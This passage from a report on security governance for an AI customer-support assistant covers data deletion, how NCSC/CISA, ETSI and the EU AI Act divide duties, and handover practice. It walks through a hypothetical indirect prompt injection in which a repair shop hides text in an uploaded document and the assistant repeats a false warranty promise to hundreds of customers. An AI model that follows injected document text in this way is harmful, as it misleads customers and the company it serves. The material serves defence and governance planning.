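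Logs are the hardest to schedule for deletion, because the company may need them for a disputed refund or an attack it discovers late. It can move the records it needs to restricted storage with a deletion date and delete the rest. Backups also need a deletion date, or a routine restoration could bring back the customers' deleted emails a year later.

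## Who is responsible after launch, and how is responsibility handed over?

Monitoring, repair, updates and disposal happen only if someone is responsible for them. For the support assistant, that could be the model provider, the appliance company or a reseller between them, and within the appliance company responsibility can pass between teams. Guidelines, standards and laws divide the work differently and use different names for the same parties.

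| Party | NCSC and CISA | ETSI | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Provider of an AI component | Developer | Provider of a general-purpose AI model |
| Appliance company | Provider of the assistant, user of the model | Developer, System Operator and Data Custodian | Provider and deployer of the assistant |
| Customer who sends an email | End user | End-user | Person entitled to know that she is dealing with AI |

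In the guidelines and the EU AI Act, a company that has an AI system built and puts it into service under its own name is a "provider", even if it rents the underlying model. The appliance company therefore can't assume that providers' duties belong to someone else.

### How the guidance divides the work

NCSC and CISA start by distinguishing a provider, who builds and maintains the system, from a user, who supplies inputs and receives outputs. They note that this split fits fewer and fewer systems, because companies build on other companies' models and services. They therefore place responsibility as far up the supply chain as possible. Whoever makes a component should take responsibility for the security of those who use it, because companies further down the chain usually lack the visibility or expertise to judge the risks. If the maker can't remove a risk, such as prompt injection, it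 should tell its customers about it and advise them how to use the component safely.

The guidelines group tasks by life-cycle stage but don't assign them to teams. They put query controls and incident plans in one stage, and logging and updates in another.

| Task | Stage in the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Put controls on the query interface | Secure deployment |
| Write and rehearse incident plans | Secure deployment |
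| Monitor and log inputs | Secure operation and maintenance |
| Test and distribute updates | Secure operation and maintenance |

A single injection can require all four in one afternoon. Staff need the logs to find the hostile text, the incident plan to know whom to call, and an update or a new control to stop the same attack from working again. If the project team owns "deployment" and leaves after launch, the remaining team may never have read the incident plan.

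ETSI goes further and states, for nearly every principle, which parties are primarily responsible. Five principles matter most after launch.

| Principle | Primarily responsible | Developer's duties | System Operator's duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6. Secure the infrastructure | Both | Protect any API it offers; publish a policy for reporting weaknesses; keep tested incident and recovery plans | The same policy and plans |
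| 10. Communicate with End-users | Nobody named; mostly System Operators in practice | Give the operator the information it needs | Explain how the system uses people's data; announce security updates |
| 11. Maintain updates | Both | Supply patches where possible and announce them | Deliver them to End-users |
| 12. Monitor behaviour | Both | Watch performance over time (recommended) | Log actions (required) and analyse the logs (recommended) |
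| 13. Dispose of data and models | Both | Involve Data Custodians and delete securely | The same |

The standard does not settle whether the model provider or the appliance company acts first in an incident. Under Principle 6, each needs an incident plan, but each plan could assume that the other company will act first. Principle 10 comes closest to resolving this, recommending that both companies help End-users and other affected people during an incident, following a process agreed in contracts with End-users. The standard has no equivalent for the contract between the two companies, beyond a recommendation that agreements with cloud services support the requirements of Principle 6.

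*Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, proposes a responsibility matrix that names the owner of each of nine jobs, including deployment approval, daily operation, incident response, redress for users and notification of regulators. It also warns that shared duties can turn into an "accountability vacuum", in which every party blames another. The appliance company can avoid that by naming one person as the owner of each job, even where several people do the work.

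### Who can act under four arrangements

Assigning a duty is useful only if its owner can carry it out, which depends on how the company gets its model. Zhou and colleagues distinguish between a public API, a private deployment in an environment the customer controls or audits, and access through an intermediary. A company can also download an open model and run it on its own servers. The table assigns each duty to whoever controls the relevant part of the system, although a contract may change some assignments.

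| Duty | Public API | Private deployment | Access through a reseller | Self-hosted open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch serving software | Model provider | Whoever the contract names | Model provider; reseller for its gateway | Operator |
| Keep customers' caches apart | Model provider; operator for its own customers | Whoever runs the engine | Model provider and reseller | Operator |
| Make the model more resistant to attack | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider | Operator, by fine-tuning or changing models |
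| Confirm which model is running | Operator, with statistical tests | Operator, if it can inspect the installation | Operator, by comparison with the official API | Operator, by checking the model files |
| Control the prompt, documents and permissions | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Notice attacks spread over many accounts | Model provider | Operator, for its own users | Reseller and model provider, each with a partial view | Operator, for its own users |
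| Keep records for investigations | Model provider and operator | Operator, plus anyone who runs the engine | All three | Operator |
| Stop the assistant | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Warn affected customers | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator |

Access through a reseller is the hardest arrangement to manage, because an incident may require records from three companies and the appliance company may have a contract with only one of them. Self-hosting makes responsibility clearer because the appliance company takes on nearly every duty, including urgent patching of the serving software at night. However, the company no longer benefits from the model provider's ability to see attacks on other customers.

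Zhou and colleagues coded 50 published defences and found that 30 need the model provider, while an operator can add the other 20 alone, on top of an unmodified API. Sorting the defences by adversary shows where operators depend least on the provider. The middle column adds up to 52 because two defences address two adversaries each.

| Adversary | Defences | Defences an operator can deploy alone |
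|---|---|---|
| Query-only user | 20 | 7 |
| Content injector | 10 | 7 |
| Provider or intermediary | 20 | 6 |
| Side-channel observer | 1 | 0 |
| Customization user | 1 | 0 |
| Supply-chain attacker | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are counts of research designs and don't measure how good the designs are. The seven that an operator can use against a content injector include Spotlighting, which adaptive attacks defeated easily, and structural designs such as CaMeL and Progent. The operator therefore has the strongest defences available against prompt injection.

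The operator has much weaker defences against its own provider. Five of the six it can deploy alone disguise or hold back sensitive text before it leaves the company, and the sixth is equality testing. All ten cryptographic or hardware defences against the provider need the provider's help. None of the frameworks that Zhou and colleagues compared entitles customers to check the model or the bill.

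### Should the model provider or the operator answer for an attack?

One argument for holding the model provider responsible is that making a model more resistant to attack benefits thousands of customers, including companies with no security staff. Many experts seem to agree that providers are responsible. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see the group's views in between. One of its 272 participants describes a consensus that model developers are primarily responsible for security vulnerabilities, but disagrees with it, arguing that the weakness is in the whole AI system, so whoever deploys the model has to manage the risk. Another participant argues that only safeguards outside the model can help, because the model treats every prompt alike.

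Both comments are anonymous, but the second matches what adaptive tests found about defences that rely on the model. It also supports making the operator responsible, since most of those outside safeguards are in the operator's code. An operator can use them only if it knows it has to. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) contrasts AI with cloud computing, where providers publish how security duties are divided between them and their customers. It argues that AI developers often leave security to ambiguous prompts, or to end users who can't fully assess the risks.

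*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), which is about AI systems with hacking abilities, supports a more precise rule. Each party should be responsible for what it actually controls, whatever the contract says, and a model provider should have to disclose more when its customers have less control. Under this rule, it is clear who is responsible for most of the support assistant's failures. The appliance company decides what the refund code permits, so it is responsible for a refund to a stranger's card. The model provider runs the shared cache, so it is responsible for a leak between tenants.

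The provider and the company share responsibility for the model's tendency to follow injected text. The provider can reduce this tendency but can't remove it, so it should publish attack success rates from adaptive tests. The company should then design the assistant on the assumption that some attacks will succeed. ETSI similarly requires Developers to tell System Operators about threats they can't resolve, and System Operators to tell End-users.

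The rule works less well when the operator has little control in practice. The appliance company can choose its model provider, but it is too small to negotiate the terms and can't see inside the service. It would be unfair to blame the company for an undisclosed model change that no reasonable test would have caught. At a minimum, the company should ask for advance notice of model changes, a deadline for reporting incidents, and usage records for each of its keys. If a provider refuses all three, that is a reason to give the assistant fewer permissions.

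### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act gives different duties to makers of general-purpose models, makers of high-risk systems, and deployers, the organisations that use AI systems under their own authority. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the Act's timetable in July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the amended dates.

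| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties; transparency rules for chatbots |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

Stand-alone high-risk systems include those used in employment, education and access to essential services, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas (*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). An assistant that answers emails about blenders probably isn't one of them. Since August 2026 it has had to tell customers that they are dealing with AI, but most of the Act's security duties would apply to the company only if it used AI for something like screening job applicants.

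Its model provider is more likely to have security duties already. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. Their providers must evaluate them, conduct and document adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and unauthorised access (Prighter, *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*). *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that, under the accompanying Code of Practice, this protection includes access controls, simulated attacks and incident response, and continues until the provider releases the model publicly or securely deletes it.

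The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models and order corrective measures, and Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also announces a confidential channel through which companies that build on a model can report its provider. The appliance company could use this channel if its model provider withheld information the law requires.

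The European Commission's *Article 53* requires model providers to give companies that build on their models enough documentation to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. Open-source models are exempt unless they carry systemic risk, so a company that hosts a small open model may have to find the model's weaknesses itself. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* reports that a company becomes a model provider through fine-tuning only if it reaches a threshold of roughly a third of the computation used for the original training, so fine-tuning the small model on a few thousand emails would not make the company a provider.

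Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a law on inference-time security for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to withstand outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, it calls for measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve attacks such as poisoned training data, adversarial examples and breaches of confidentiality. It doesn't name prompt injection, but the general wording seems to cover it. It requires an "appropriate" level of security without setting an acceptable success rate for attacks, and leaves the Commission to encourage benchmarks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Articles 15 and 55.

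*Article 72*, as reproduced by Springlex, requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life. Deployers may supply some of this data. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor the system, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a risk. After a serious incident, they must immediately tell the provider, then the authorities.

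The European Commission's *Article 73* then gives the provider at most 15 days to send its own report to the authorities in ordinary cases, 10 after a death, and two after a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first. The period runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" learns of the incident, so a deployer that left a complaint unread for nine days might leave the provider only six. If the deployer can't reach the provider, the provider's reporting duties pass to the deployer. The law firm Freshfields reports that a provider counts as unreachable after 24 hours without a reply.

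Article 73 also requires a provider to tell the authorities before it investigates by altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause of an incident. A team that normally responds to problems by rolling back the prompt and rebuilding the document index would need to save a copy of both first.

There will probably be little to report under Article 73 before December 2027, although artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives its start date as 2 August 2026. The postponement that Cuatrecasas describes covers a different chapter, but that chapter contains the rules that classify systems as high-risk.

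Deployers can miss these duties if they read only the provisions addressed to providers. A practitioner writing for IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, says some companies dismiss the work as "the vendor's job".

### One injection, four months after launch

The appliance company launches its support assistant on 2 March. The project team tests it thoroughly and records one accepted risk, that the assistant will repeat any false statement in its documents. The risk seems small because the company's own staff write every document. On 30 April the project team disbands and gives the support department the system prompt, a user manual and a password for the dashboard. The IT department closes the project team's accounts.

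On 18 May a support manager lets repair shops upload service reports to a folder that the assistant searches. She sees this as a convenience, and nobody has told her that documents from outsiders invalidate the earlier risk decision. ETSI requires companies to manage the security risks of a new setting at any stage of a system's life, but the people who would have recognised this risk have left.

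On 12 June a dishonest repair shop uploads a report with hidden text stating that all blenders now have a ten-year warranty. The shop bills the company for warranty repairs, so it gains from every customer who believes this. The assistant starts repeating the claim to about ten customers a day. No refund limit applies, because the assistant isn't paying anyone.

A clerk notices one of these replies on 2 July. The table shows how the next twelve days could go.

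| Day | Event | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The clerk tells her supervisor, who corrects that one reply | A contact for security reports |
| 3 | After a second complaint, the supervisor looks for the former project lead | A current owner |
| 5 | The lead suspects an injection but can no longer read the logs | Log access |
| 7 | The model provider replies that its service is working normally | An agreed division of duties |
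| 9 | IT restores access, and the lead finds the hostile report in two hours | – |
| 10 | Two managers each believe that the other must approve a shutdown | Authority to shut down |
| 12 | A director approves; staff remove the report and close the folder | – |

The model provider's answer on day 7 is correct. The provider can't see the company's folder or know how long the warranty lasts, so it is the wrong company for the supervisor to ask.

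By day 12, about 320 customers have received the false promise, 200 of them before the clerk noticed it and 120 afterwards. An owner with log access and authority to act could have stopped it on day 0, sparing nearly all of the last 120. A faster response would not have helped the first 200. To prevent those replies, someone would have had to review the new folder in May, or notice in June that the assistant's answers about warranties had changed.

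After the report is removed, somebody still has to find the 320 customers, decide whether the company will honour the promise, and deal with the repair shop. The support team can find the customers, but the other two tasks need a manager and probably a lawyer.

### What a handover must transfer

The project team handed over what was needed to run the assistant but almost nothing explaining why it was safe. A complete handover has seven parts.

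| Item | What the support team should have received |
|---|---|
| Threat model | Who might attack, by which routes, and which assumptions the defences depend on |
| Accepted risks | Each risk, the person who accepted it, the reason, and the changes that would reopen the decision |
| Tested versions | The exact model, prompt, document sources, permissions and software that passed the security tests |
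| Behavioural baseline | Normal refund rates and token use, and saved answers to a fixed set of test emails |
| Log access | Working accounts that show replies, retrieved documents and tool calls |
| Authority to shut down | A named person on every shift who may stop all or part of the assistant without asking anyone |
| Contacts | The model provider's security desk, IT, the privacy officer, a lawyer and the former project lead |

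The record of accepted risks would have helped most in May. A note saying "reopen this decision before adding any document that outsiders can write" would have reached the manager at the right time, provided the folder settings displayed it. A routine review 90 days after the handover would have fallen on 29 July, long after the damage.

The behavioural baseline could have exposed the attack. If one of the fixed test emails had asked about a blender's warranty and someone had run the set each morning, the false answer could have appeared by 13 June. The model might not retrieve the hostile report every time, so a few differently worded questions would be safer than one.

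Written instructions can still be wrong, so the new team should try them before the old one leaves. The new team should be able to find the documents the assistant used for a randomly chosen reply, switch off refunds, restore the last tested version and contact the model provider's security desk, all without help. IT should close the old accounts only after the new ones have worked. If the assistant's model or training data passes to another company, such as an outsourcing firm, ETSI also requires the owner to involve its Data Custodians and securely dispose of the transferred assets.

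### One team throughout, or a handover?

The company could avoid this handover by keeping the project team in charge. The people who chose the defences would remember the assumptions behind them, and would have to deal with the consequences of their own shortcuts. NCSC and CISA use the term technical debt for shortcuts that save time now but create more work later, and expect AI systems to have a lot of it. If the project team leaves at launch, the people who take over inherit debt they may not know about.

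But even a permanent team changes. Suppose it has three members and each has a 20% chance of leaving in any year. The chance that all three are still there after two years is

0.8^(3 × 2) ≈ 26%

So the company will probably have to hand over somebody's knowledge anyway, and without a formal handover date it may never write that knowledge down. Three people also can't comfortably cover all 168 hours of a week, since each would be on call for 56 of them. A team that designed a defence may be slow to believe a report that the defence has failed. An operations team has more people, established routines for incidents and less attachment to the design, but it may treat an odd reply as a customer-service problem.

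The appliance company would do better to keep one named owner through the launch and let the support department run the assistant from day to day. The former project lead could hold that role for the first six months, with a few hours a week set aside for it and an approval step for new document sources or permissions. In the warranty case, that person would still have had log access on 2 July and the authority to stop the replies the same day. The approval step might have kept the repair shops' folder out of the assistant. After six months, a member of the support department can take over once they have completed the same practical tests.
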